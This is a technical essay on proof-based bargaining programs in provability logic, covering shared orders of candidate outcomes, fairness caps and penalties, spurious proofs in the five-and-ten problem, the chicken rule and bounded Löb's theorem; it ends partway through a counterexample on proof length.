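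The level of a grid point is the number of vertical and horizontal grid lines crossed on the way from O to that point, including the lines the point lies on. P has level 3, because reaching it means crossing two vertical lines and one horizontal line. Q also has level 3, R has level 2 and O has level 0. LaVictoire requires the shared order to put points with higher levels before points with lower levels. This leaves two possible orders in the bargaining game: P, Q, R, O and Q, P, R, O.

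To see why the requirement is needed, suppose both authors think P is fair, but the shared order violates the requirement by beginning with R. Both programs accept R, so they agree on it at stage 1, and X loses a unit for no benefit to Y.

When each author favours their own side, the order of outcomes within a level does not affect the agreement. The two caps then meet at a corner that the players can reach. Any other grid point within both caps gives at least one side less than the corner and neither side more, so it lies fewer lines from O. The corner is therefore the only mutually acceptable point at its level or above, and every order that respects levels leads to it.

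All pure outcomes on the frontier have the same level, so a level-respecting order can arrange them in any way. Suppose there are k of them, listed from X's lowest payoff to its highest. Each step along the list gains one vertical line and loses one horizontal line, so every outcome has level k + 1.

### One stage for each outcome

Fallenstein proposed the staged searches in PA+N for this setting, where N is an outcome's place in a commonly known order. A program that rejects an outcome skips that outcome's stage, and the other stages keep their numbers.

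With such lists, the programs agree on the first outcome in the shared order that both accept, by the row-by-row argument given for separate lists. Unlike with separately ordered lists, empty stages cannot change the result, because each outcome has only one stage.

Here is the case where X's author thinks P is fair and Y's author thinks Q is fair.

| Stage | Theory | Outcome | X's program | Y's program |
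|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+1 | P | searches | skips |
| 2 | PA+2 | Q | skips | searches |
| 3 | PA+3 | R | searches | searches |
| 4 | none needed | O | default | default |

The searches for P and Q fail because only one program would output each of them, and the programs agree on R at stage 3. Under the order Q, P, R, O, the first two rows swap and the result is still R. Neither author has a reason to prefer one of these orders over the other, so they should find it easy to settle on one.

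A program that rejects an outcome must keep the shared numbering for the rest, even when the authors agree about fairness. Suppose both authors think P is fair and the shared order is Q, P, R, O. X's program rejects Q. Y's program accepts every outcome because it caps X at 3, which is what X gets under P. If X's program leaves stage 1 empty, both programs search for P at stage 2 and agree on it. If X's author instead moved P and R up a stage, X's program would search for P at stage 1 and R at stage 2, while Y's searched for Q, P and R at stages 1, 2 and 3. The programs would never search for the same outcome at the same stage, so the result would be O.

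Programs that share an order still need the injectivity condition. If the supplier and the buyer shared the order Monday, Tuesday, Friday, but each skipped the day that only the other accepts, they would still miss their Friday agreement. The discussion of *A closer look at modal bargaining agents*, a follow-up to LaVictoire's proposal, also covers the condition.

### When both authors are generous

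In the cases so far, at least one author thought their own favourite outcome was fair. Suppose instead that X's author thinks Q is fair and Y's author thinks P is fair. Then X's cap on Y and Y's cap on X are both 3. No outcome in the game exceeds either cap, so both programs accept every outcome.

The programs agree on P at stage 1 if the order is P, Q, R, O, and on Q if the order is Q, P, R, O. The code for accepting outcomes and the authors' views of fairness are the same in both cases, so in this case the order alone determines which outcome is selected.

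The four combinations of views compare as follows.

| Fair to X's author | Fair to Y's author | Accepted by both | Result with P first | Result with Q first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R, O | R | R |
| P | P | P, R, O | P | P |
| Q | Q | Q, R, O | Q | Q |
| Q | P | P, Q, R, O | P | Q |

The two caps in the last row meet at (3, 3), which the players cannot reach. The nearest reachable grid points are P and Q, which are at the same level.

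The last row, where each negotiator wants to give the other more, gives the authors a reason to care about the order, because they have to settle it before they know which row they are in. If Y's author expects to be generous and thinks that X's author may be too, an order with P first could leave Y one unit worse off. Methods by which the programs might find an order for themselves therefore have to work even when the authors want different orders.

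The gap is in the fairness rule and would exist even without proof search. Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), part of a series he describes as joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, generalises Yudkowsky's principle to a setting with no list of candidates. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not count itself as exploited. The procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's set. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome exists if the sets satisfy a continuity condition. If there are several, the procedure picks one "arbitrarily".

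In one of his examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma choose how likely they are to cooperate. The first objects only to cooperating more than the second does. The second always cooperates and considers any outcome in which it does so fair. Every probability of cooperation by the first player is then acceptable to both, and every one is Pareto optimal. If the first player never cooperates, it gets 2 and the second loses 1, while if it always cooperates, each gets 1. The fairness sets do not single out one of these outcomes, so in a modal bargaining agent the shared order determines the outcome by default.

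### Taylor's repair and what it wastes

Jessica Taylor suggested a stricter acceptance rule under which the order is no longer needed for this. A program accepts an outcome only if it gives neither side more than the point its author thinks fair. The players can always reach the best point within both authors' limits, since it gives neither side more than either author's fair point does. On the grid, it is the only mutually acceptable point at its level or above.

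With the repair, the programs still reach R when X's author thinks P is fair and Y's thinks Q is. Two authors who both favour P still get P. The repair makes a difference when both authors are generous, so that X's thinks Q is fair and Y's thinks P is. X's author now rejects P because it would give X 3 instead of 2, and Y's author rejects Q for the corresponding reason. Only R and O are left, and the programs agree on R under either order.

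So the programmers no longer have a reason to fight over the order, but they lose a unit of surplus. Both sides would have accepted P under the old rule, and P gives X one more than R does without giving Y any less. Taylor acknowledged that the repair leads to worse solutions. A critic of the proposal gave the example of two people dividing a dollar. If each offered to let the other keep all of it, the repair would require them to burn the dollar. If each offered the other 60 cents and asked for 40, each would get 40 and they would burn the remaining 20.

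The critic proposed instead to treat an agreement as the start of another round. After agreeing on R, the programs would consider only outcomes that both sides like at least as much as R, and would continue in this way until nothing changed. In the bargaining game, the second round would contain P, Q and R, so the programs would again have to choose between P and Q. If the programs' authors favour their own sides, another round also restores the incentive to hold out, since refusing to move from one's favourite might now bring something better than R. No one in that discussion found an obvious way to write the second round as a set of provability tests.

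Another proposal from the discussion keeps the surplus by changing what the programs output. Each program names an amount for its own side, and both sides get nothing if the two amounts are not feasible together. The programs start at a large multiple of what their authors think their own sides are due, then work down through a shared sequence of smaller multiples. In the bargaining game, two generous authors each think their own side is due 2. If the players can use lotteries and the sequence includes 5/4, the programs can stop at that multiple, which gives each side 2.5. This treats the two authors alike and wastes nothing. Programs whose authors favour their own sides go on to a second phase and reach approximately the same corner as before. The proposal requires lotteries, and the authors must share the sequence of steps instead of an order over outcomes.

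### A small penalty for large claims

The simple cap has another weakness when only one side makes an excessive claim. Suppose X's author thinks that P is fair. If Y's author agrees, Y gets 2. If Y's author insists on Q and the programs settle on R, Y still gets 2, but X drops from 3 to 2. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined "pirates", players who choose the outcome that hurts the other side most whenever their own payoff is the same. The simple cap lets a pirate, or an opponent that merely makes a small error, reduce X's payoff.

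In Yudkowsky's own version, each author prepares a descending series of bargains, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with their own payoff first. Each step lowers both sides' payoffs, so that a more extreme claim always leaves the claimant with less. If the bargains become too skewed, the series stops well above the default, and the program then falls back on the default. Yudkowsky adds that the loss must still be real after accounting for the other side's alternatives. For example, selling someone half as many goods at an unfair price is no penalty if they can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

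The penalty can be very small. *Ultimatum Game* gives a formula for a game in which a proposer offers a share of 10 dollars and a responder accepts or rejects it, with nothing for either side after a rejection. A responder who thinks 5 dollars is fair accepts a lower offer q with probability

> (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The responder accepts an offer of 4 dollars about 83% of the time, so the proposer expects about 4.99 dollars from it. The responder accepts an offer of 1 dollar about 55% of the time, which gives the proposer an expected 4.97 dollars or so. Both are less than the 5 dollars from a fair offer, and the responder still gets something from proposers who sincerely disagree about what is fair. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would expect 5 dollars from any of these offers, and the pirate exploits that indifference.

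Garrabrant gives an example in which both players impose a penalty. Each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and it lowers its cap on what the other gets by 0.1 for every unit it falls short of 1.1. The penalties reduce what each player gets from 0.8 to about 0.77.

In the bargaining game, X's author thinks P is fair. X gets one unit less at R than at P, so at the same rate the cap on Y's payoff drops from 2 to 1.9, and R is no longer acceptable. Y's author applies the same penalty to X. The best outcome within both caps gives each side 17/9, or about 1.89. If lotteries are available, the programs can reach it by agreeing on R with probability 17/18 and on nothing otherwise. By claiming Q, Y now gets a ninth of a unit less than it would by accepting P.

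Several commenters thought this loss was unnecessary. Two authors who honestly disagree would both do better without a penalty, and a program reliably committed to ignoring blackmail should not need one. One commenter compared the penalty to training wheels, useful until the parties can trust each other's decision procedures. That seems right for a single match between two fixed programs, but authors usually must choose a program before they know its opponent.

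The discussion of the post also includes an argument about populations. Without a penalty, even a few opponents who accept a skewed bargain make it worthwhile to demand one from everybody, and two authors who have both reasoned this way waste value when they meet. Suppose the order is P, Q, R, O, and most of the programs in X's role have authors who think P is fair, while a few have generous authors who think Q is. By claiming Q, Y's author gains one unit against each generous opponent, because the programs would otherwise agree on P. Without a penalty, Y's author loses nothing against the rest, so a single generous opponent makes the claim worthwhile. With the penalty above, Y's author loses a ninth of a unit against each of the rest, so the claim is worthwhile only if more than one opponent in ten is generous.

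The order again affects which author is tempted to exaggerate. If Q came first, Y would get Q from a generous opponent anyway, so X's author would be tempted instead. The penalty does not affect the choice between P and Q when both authors are generous, because each program still accepts both.

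## Spurious proofs and the order in which they are found

In the programs described so far, an author weighs the payoffs and puts the candidates in order, and the program only searches for proofs of what the other side will output. A program could instead weigh the payoffs itself. For each possible action a, it would look for a proof of a statement of the form "if I do a, I get u", and then take the action with the highest u. Its author would not have to foresee every game it might play. But a proof it finds can lead such a program to choose badly, and whether this happens depends on the order in which it searches.

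### Conditionals with a false "if"

The design comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed for situations where the world responds to what a decision procedure would choose, for example because someone has predicted the choice. Slepnev (2011) gave a precise version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The world is a program that contains the agent, and the agent can read both its own code and the world's. The agent uses a halting oracle to determine whether PA proves a given statement. *A primer on provability logic* notes that provability logic suits these agents as well as the ones that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the depth table works for them too.

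The problem lies in the word "if", because in logic "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So when a program does not do a, the statement "if I do a, I get u" is true for every u. In Slepnev's example, an agent in a deterministic world can truly say of any action it does not take, "if I had taken it, Santa would have appeared." If the world is also computable, statements like this are provable.

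Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term "spurious proof" for a valid proof about the consequences of an action that holds only because the agent does not take that action. Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty, because an agent that is certain it will not take action *a* has to divide by zero to calculate the probability of any outcome given *a*.

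Spurious proofs can do harm because a program may reject an action as a result of one. They would be harmless if they only concerned actions that the program had already rejected for good reasons.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program has to take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the program can end up with the 5, even though "if I take the 5, I get 5" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" both have easy proofs.

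For each action, the program tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it tries 5 first for the 5-dollar bill and 0 first for the 10-dollar bill. Let T be the statement that the program takes the 5-dollar bill. The steps marked with a star need information about the program's search order.

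1. From the code of the world, PA proves "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5".
2. PA can verify that proof, so PA proves that the statement in step 1 is provable.
3. ★ PA therefore proves that the program records a payoff of 5 for taking the 5.
4. Suppose T is provable. Then it is also provable that the program does not take the 10.
5. It follows that "if the program takes the 10, it gets 0" is provable, because its "if" is provably false.
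6. ★ The program therefore records a payoff of 0 for taking the 10.
7. Since 5 is more than 0, the program takes the 5. PA has now proved "if T is provable, then T".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T. If PA is sound, the program does take the 5.

The starred steps infer that because a proof exists, the program stops at it. In step 6, taking the 10 also provably pays 10, so PA must prove that the program tries 0 before 10. In step 3, PA must prove that the program tries 5 first, because it cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot rule out proofs of other payoffs for taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen points out that PA cannot always justify these steps. If it could, the same argument would also prove that the program takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

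The depth table gives the same result.

| Row | Payoff recorded for the 5 | Payoff recorded for the 10 | Program takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (first one tried) | 0 (first one tried) | the 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 (it did not take the 10 in row 0) | the 5 |
| 2 and on | 5 | 0 | the 5 |

In row 0, every search succeeds at once, so the program records the first payoff it tries for each bill. It takes the 5 there, which keeps "if I take the 10, I get 0" true for the next row, and the same happens in each later row. Searching longer does not help, because the program never reaches a row where it takes the 10 and receives its actual payoff.

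Demski and Garrabrant describe a version in which the agent, instead of running two separate searches, looks for a single proof that gives the payoffs of both actions. If the proof puts the 5 ahead, the agent takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10 by default. Surprisingly, with enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5. Because of Löb's theorem, the program does what it is set to do after finding a proof, as FairBot does, and here that means taking the smaller bill. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the choice of default determines this result. If the agent instead looks for any proof about what the actions pay and takes the better action, the result depends on the order in which it searches.

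They also consider making the agent slightly uncertain, since even an agent that knows its code perfectly may be unsure about its hardware. This often fails, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%. Uncertainty can also make the comparison meaningful but wrong. If an agent would go right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, its estimate of the outcome of going right assumes damaged circuits.

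### Only the first payoff tried matters

Benson-Tilsen's main result predicts what such a program will do from its search order, assuming that the payoff depends only on the action taken and that PA can prove each action's true payoff. The program's choice then depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff the program tries for that action.

For each action, the program records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tries. Suppose it records a false payoff for some action. PA also proves the true payoff, so it proves two different payoffs for that action and therefore proves that the program does not take it. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the program must have stopped at the first one it tried.

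With two actions, the program takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both of these:

- the true payoff of the worse action
- the first payoff it tries for the worse action

With more actions, one can go through them once, comparing each with the winner so far. Benson-Tilsen shows that the program takes the last winner.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the program takes the 10 when the recorded payoffs are equal. There are nine combinations of first payoffs.

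| First payoff tried for the 5 | 0 first for the 10 | 5 first for the 10 | 10 first for the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 10 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |

The program in the line-by-line argument first tries to prove a payoff of 5 for taking the 5 and a payoff of 0 for taking the 10. It takes the 5, because 0 is lower than both the true payoff of taking the 5 and the first payoff tried for it. If the program instead tries a payoff of 10 first for both options, it takes the 10, because the true payoff of taking the 5 cannot exceed 10.

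The tie-breaking rule matters too. If the program took the 5 whenever the recorded payoffs were equal, five of the nine combinations, rather than two, would lead to the 5. Trying 10 first for both bills would still be safe. In row 0, both bills would have a recorded payoff of 10, so the program would take the 5 and get 5. From row 1 on, "if I take the 5, I get 10" would no longer be provable, so the program would record 5 for that bill and take the 10.

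Optimistic searches are safer than pessimistic ones. If the program records too high a payoff for an action, it tends to take the action, which refutes the false statement. If it records too low a payoff, it avoids the action, so nothing refutes the statement.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that an author who knows only the actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best result only by having the program try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the program starts lower for one action, a second action might truly pay more than that starting point and the first might pay more still, but the program would never take the first. This argument requires a possible payoff higher than the second action's, so there is a small exception when the list of payoffs is short. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the action that wins ties can safely start at 5, provided that the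 other starts at 10.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov suggested an older remedy, known as the chicken rule or playing chicken with the universe. Before looking at any payoffs, the program checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the program will not take that action. If there is such a proof, the program takes the action immediately.

If PA is sound, it cannot prove that the program will not take action a, because such a proof would make the program take a. It also cannot prove a false payoff for a, because that proof and the proof of the true payoff would together show that the program does not take a. Each search can therefore find only the true payoff, so the order in which it tries payoffs no longer matters.

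Slepnev's 2011 model applies the chicken rule to Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000 dollars, and a second holds a million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. PA proves from the code that taking only the second box pays a million and taking both pays 1,000. The rule guarantees that PA proves no other payoffs for these actions, so the agent takes only the second box.

Searching for the highest payoff first has the same effect without a separate rule. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a program of this type:

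```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "if I do a, the outcome is o":
            do a and stop
do the first action
```

Suppose PA proved that this program does not do a. Then PA would also prove that doing a leads to the best outcome, so the program would stop during its first round. If it stopped at a, it would do a, and PA would have proved something false. If it stopped at another action, PA would have proved that this action leads to the best outcome, and the program would get that outcome by taking it. So if PA is sound, either the program gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious proofs.

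The protection covers only the program's own choices. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the same search to find the best action for another agent that always chooses Low. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent never chooses Med, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3. A search that considers Med before High therefore recommends Med. The agent never acts on the recommendation, so nothing refutes it.

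Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying even for a program's own choices, because it sabotages the program's knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether a program that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule also carries over poorly to programs that reason with probabilities. In one framework, a rule of taking any action that has probability 0 may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal amount. But his result about search orders suggests that something this unappealing may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

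### A hostile supplier of proofs

A program can lose control of the search order if it gets its proofs from someone else. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012) constructs an agent that receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means. To show that action a is best, the proof must establish that the agent gets utility u if it takes a, and at most u if it does not.

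In the example, action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays 10. The supplier is a program that goes through all possible proofs, looking only for a proof of this statement:

> If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most 5.

Suppose there is such a proof. The supplier finds it and hands it to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1. The first half of the statement is then true because action 1 yields 5, and the second half is true because its "if" clause is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. The supplier finds the proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

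The construction needs a separate supplier program because a proof cannot contain itself. The statement therefore refers to what the agent does when given the supplier's output, and the supplier's code can describe that output without including it.

Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof contains no error. In the discussion of the post, Nesov attributes the danger to two features: the supplier ignores genuine arguments and accepts only the spurious one, and the agent acts on what it receives. In effect, the supplier's search order has a single entry. A supplier could use the same method to make the agent take any action the supplier chose.

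Such a supplier can arise without malice. As cousin_it points out, a search that favours actions with short proofs could find a spurious proof first by accident. The spurious proof could even lead to the right action for the wrong reason. If the alternative to action 1 yielded 0 after a long computation, the agent might choose action 1 because of a proof that did not involve the computation.

### Betrayal and bad selection

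Relying on proofs could lead to a bad outcome for a negotiating program in two ways. In a betrayal, the program does its part of an agreement and the other program does not. In a bad selection, both programs do their parts, but another available agreement would have been better for one side and no worse for the other.

If PA is sound, a program that outputs an agreement only after proving that the other program outputs it too is never the only one to output it. This holds regardless of how the proof was found, who supplied it or which agreement the program tried first. A program that compares payoffs has similar protection. If it takes an action, PA cannot have proved a false payoff for that action, so the program gets the payoff it recorded. Only the payoffs recorded for actions it does not take can be false, and these can make it miss a better agreement.

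For an example of bad selection, suppose Y outputs whatever X outputs, so that X would really get 3 from P and 2 from either Q or R. When X looks for a proof of each output's payoff, it tries 0 first for P and Q, and 2 first for R. In row 0, it records those three numbers and outputs R. In every later row, it can still prove that P and Q would give it 0, because it has not output either of them. The programs agree on R, and each side gets 2. Y would have agreed to P, which would have given X one more unit without reducing Y's payoff. If X had tried 3 first for every output, it would have reached P.

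The programs with candidate lists do not rely on conditionals about their own actions, so they never reason from a false antecedent. They can still make a bad selection through a self-fulfilling proof. If both lists begin with R, the programs prove that they will agree on R, and the proof is not spurious because each program does output R. If both lists had begun with P, the programs would have proved that they would agree on P instead. A spurious proof makes the better agreement look worthless to the payoff-comparing program, whereas the list programs stop before they reach it.

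A supplier of proofs can exploit this too. Suppose X and Y receive proofs from a supplier instead of searching for them, and each outputs an agreement in its acceptable set if it receives a valid proof that the other will output the same one. A supplier that wants R looks only for a proof that both programs output R when given what it supplies. If there is such a proof, both programs receive it and output R. This implication is provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The supplier can bring about P or Q in the same way if both programs accept that agreement.

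The supplier therefore chooses the agreement that the candidate lists would otherwise determine. It can pick any agreement that both programs accept, or withhold a proof and leave them at O, but it cannot make either program output an agreement outside its acceptable set. If X's author thinks P is fair and Y's author thinks Q is fair, the simple cap on the other side's payoff leaves R as the only agreement the supplier can bring about. The agent in the 2012 construction has no acceptable set, so it lacks this protection.

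### When both negotiators search their best outcome first

A lone program guarantees itself the best result by trying its own best outcome first. If two negotiators both do this, X starts with P and Y starts with Q. Their lists are opposed, and when every search is in PA, they end at O, which leaves both with nothing.

Benson-Tilsen's guarantee does not apply to two such negotiators, because it assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. X's payoff from outputting P depends on whether Y outputs P, and Y's output depends on Y's own searches. The same output can therefore have different payoffs in different rows of the depth table. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 model, one commenter noted that the known solutions for non-identical programs worked only because they "privilege one of the outcomes apriori", as FairBot does with cooperation. The commenter saw no way to start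 for games with unequal payoffs, such as the bargaining game.

The chicken rule has a similar problem, because the program has to check its actions in some order. The order doesn't matter for a lone program when PA is sound and proves the true payoff of each action, since none of the checks succeeds. But suppose two programs with the chicken rule play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. If both check defection first, both defect in row 0 and cooperate in row 1. From row 2 on, each can prove that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3, so both cooperate.

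If one program checks defection first and the other checks cooperation first, exactly one of them defects in row 0, and they swap actions in row 1. In row 2, each can prove that defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect and get 1. From row 3 on, neither can prove any payoff for defecting, because defecting has yielded 5 in one row and 1 in another. Slepnev's program stops with an error when it cannot find a payoff for every action, so both programs fail.

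The order of actions matters just as much when both negotiators use Soares and Fallenstein's best-first search. In the next table, X and Y use this search in the bargaining game, with "output nothing" as a fourth action, written as a dash. X always tries its outputs in the order P, Q, R, nothing. Y tries Q before P in the middle column and uses the same order as X in the last column. Each entry gives X's output and then Y's.

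| Row | Y tries Q before P | Y tries P before Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P, Q | P, P |
| 1 | Q, P | P, Q |
| 2 | R, R | Q, R |
| 3 | –, – | R, – |
| 4 | R, R | –, P |
| 5 | R, R | Q, Q |
| 6 | R, R | R, R |
| 7 and on | R, R | –, – |

In both columns, each program first looks for an output that provably gives a payoff of 3. Such a proof exists for any output the program has not tried in an earlier row, because the "if" clause is false for that output.

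When Y tries Q before P, the programs fail to match with P and Q in the first two rows. Both output R in row 2 and get 2 each, and both output nothing in row 3. By then, neither can prove that any output yields 3, so they search for one that yields 2. R has yielded 2 every time they output it, so they settle on R.

When both programs try P first, they agree on P in row 0. X gets the payoff of 3 it was searching for, but Y gets only 2 and moves on to Q. X stays with P for one more row. Their outputs next match in row 5, on Q, and in row 6, on R. Neither agreement lasts, because each program had already output Q and R in earlier rows without a match. By row 7, each of P, Q and R has given each program different payoffs in different rows, so neither program can prove a payoff for outputting any of them. Outputting nothing has always given a payoff of 0, so both programs settle on it.

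For a lone program whose payoffs are provable, the order in which this search tries its actions only breaks ties. For these two negotiators, the order determines whether they get 2 each or nothing, and they get nothing when both use the same order.

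## Proof length, time limits and defaults as unstated orderings

Real computers have no halting oracle, so a real program must eventually stop searching. It usually checks every proof up to a fixed length k and then gives up. This limit changes little when there is only one candidate, but when there are several it can impose an order among them that nobody wrote down.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

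Critch measures the length of a proof in characters, like the size of a text file, because a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store. His bounded version of Löb's theorem is about a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as a program's limit:

> Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold such that PA proves p(k) for every k above it.

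The theorem holds for PA and its extensions if the proof language allows abbreviations and compact notation for numbers, such as binary, and if the function f grows fast enough. A proof about programs with limit k must include k, which takes about log k characters, and the argument also needs room to verify inside PA that certain proofs exist. Critch expects that in a well-designed proof system this verification is only a constant factor longer than the proof it verifies. In that case, f only has to grow faster than log k.

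FairBot easily meets this condition. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its own copy. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) with at most k characters, so f(k) is k. The theorem gives one proof of fixed length that covers every k above the threshold. Applying that proof to a particular limit adds roughly as many characters as the limit has digits, and a billion has only 30 binary digits. For large k, the resulting proof is well under k characters long, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

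If k is too small to allow any such proof, both copies defect. Critch proves that the threshold exists but does not calculate it. One open problem that Critch and colleagues list is to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, so that software for evaluating matches could report how large k has to be.

The two programs can have different code and different limits. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation fits within its limit plus an allowance, G, that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if G grows fast enough and both limits are large enough. The same holds in the bargaining game for two programs that accept only P.

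Critch and colleagues point out that the proof of the bounded theorem does not depend on the order in which a program examines strings. The order does affect the running time. An alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but two programs that tried the right proof first would cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues expect practical systems to use heuristic search, as the proof assistants HOL and Coq do. They conjecture that two FairBots built this way could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and ask how much the two implementations could differ.

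### Acting on the first proof found

Suppose an author would accept any of several agreements and sees no need to rank them. The program could go through all proofs and act on the first acceptance it finds:

```
for each string s of at most k characters, shortest first, then alphabetically:
    if s is a proof that the other program outputs c, for some c that I accept:
        output c and stop
output nothing
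```

Even when the author has written no candidate list, the order in which the program enumerates proofs can decide the agreement. Suppose Y runs X and copies its output, while X looks for a proof of the conditional "if I output c, Y outputs c". The conditional is true for P, Q and R, and each version has a short proof from Y's code. If the shortest proofs differ only in the letter, X finds the one for P first, because P comes before Q and R in the alphabet, and X gets 3.

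If agreement Q had been labelled "A" instead, X would have found the proof for that agreement first and got 2, with the same payoffs and search procedure. A longer name, like a later letter, puts an agreement's proof later in the search, as does any feature of the proof language that makes statements about that agreement longer.

When both programs run the loop above, the order affects the agreement less directly. Y outputs only one thing, so if PA is sound, at most one of "Y outputs P", "Y outputs Q" and "Y outputs R" has a proof, and the programs have no competing proofs to choose between. But the enumeration is part of each program's code, so changing it can change what the programs output and therefore what anyone can prove about them.

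To show that two such programs agree on P, one would try to establish the premise of the bounded theorem:

1. Suppose a proof well within the limit shows that both programs output P.
2. Each program's search then contains a proof that the other outputs P, so it stops at that proof or at an earlier one.
3. If it stops at an earlier proof that the other outputs Q or R, it outputs Q or R.
4. The premise therefore follows only if PA can show that no such earlier proof exists.

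For a program that accepts only P, step 3 never arises. For the program above, a proof in PA cannot rule out the earlier proofs by arguing that they would lead to a contradiction, because that would assume PA's consistency. It can check the earlier strings one by one, but their number grows exponentially with the length limit. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10^300 strings of up to 1,000 characters. A proof that checks them all is vastly longer than 1,000 characters, and extending the search far enough to include it adds more strings to check.

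A cleverer proof might avoid the exhaustive check, but it would have to use some fact about the enumeration. If an argument for P did not depend on the order, it would also work for Q, and PA would prove that Y outputs both.

Neither Critch's theorem nor the results of Critch and colleagues cover this case. The depth table does not help either, because it records whether a proof exists but not where the proof comes in the enumeration. With a finite k, the two programs stop and have a definite outcome, but finding it may require running the whole search.

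The discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), a post on proof-based cooperation, reaches the same obstacle through a hypothetical agent made of a "quant", which writes reports on what each action leads to, and a "manager", which acts on the first report it gets. The quant searches through proofs in an order set by an unknown random seed. For any given seed, one can run the agent and see what it does. But proving that it takes the same action for every seed requires assuming consistency, so that only one report can turn up.

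Another participant in that discussion suggested using proof length deliberately in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program finds the shortest proof that it can get mutual cooperation, then searches somewhat further for a proof that it could defect while its opponent cooperates. It cooperates if the extra search fails. Without that search, it might cooperate with CooperateBot just because the proof of mutual cooperation was easier to find. The limit on the extra search also bounds how much the opponent must check before relying on cooperation. The participant had not vetted the proposal and warned that it could easily break.

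### A separate budget for each stage

A fixed candidate list avoids the problem at the first stage if each candidate has its own limit on proof length. Suppose each program first searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other outputs P, and then searches, under a separate limit, for a proof that the other outputs Q. If the first search succeeds, the program outputs P, regardless of what it could have proved about Q. The premise of Critch's theorem then follows from the code, and the programs agree on P for large enough k.

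At later stages, the programs again have to prove that an earlier search fails. Suppose X has the list (P, Q) and Y has (–, Q). To prove that X outputs Q, Y must prove that X's search for P fails. Checking every string within X's first budget is not feasible, because even a budget of 100 characters allows more than 10^30 strings in a two-symbol alphabet.

The stronger theories used for unlimited searches shorten this step. Suppose X searches for P in PA+1, both programs search for Q in PA+2, and every search has a budget of k. As before, PA+2 proves from Y's code that X's first search fails, and a single proof covers every k. Critch's theorem also applies to extensions of PA, so using it with PA+2 shows that the programs agree on Q for large enough k. This follows from his theorem but is not a published result.

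The argument does not apply directly to the lists (P, Q, R) and (Q, P, R), because neither program's code rules out its partner's first candidate. The open problem about CDEBot's second search is similar.

Budgets can also override the written order. Suppose both lists are (P, Q), but X's first budget is too small for any proof that Y outputs P. X then never outputs P, so the programs can agree on Q at best, which gives X a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

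### Shorter proofs and genuine consequences

Preferring the shortest proof would make sense if short proofs were more likely to describe what an action would really lead to. Garrabrant informally conjectured such a link. Roughly, when "if A, then B" is much easier to prove than "if A, then not B", B would really happen if A were true.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

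1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
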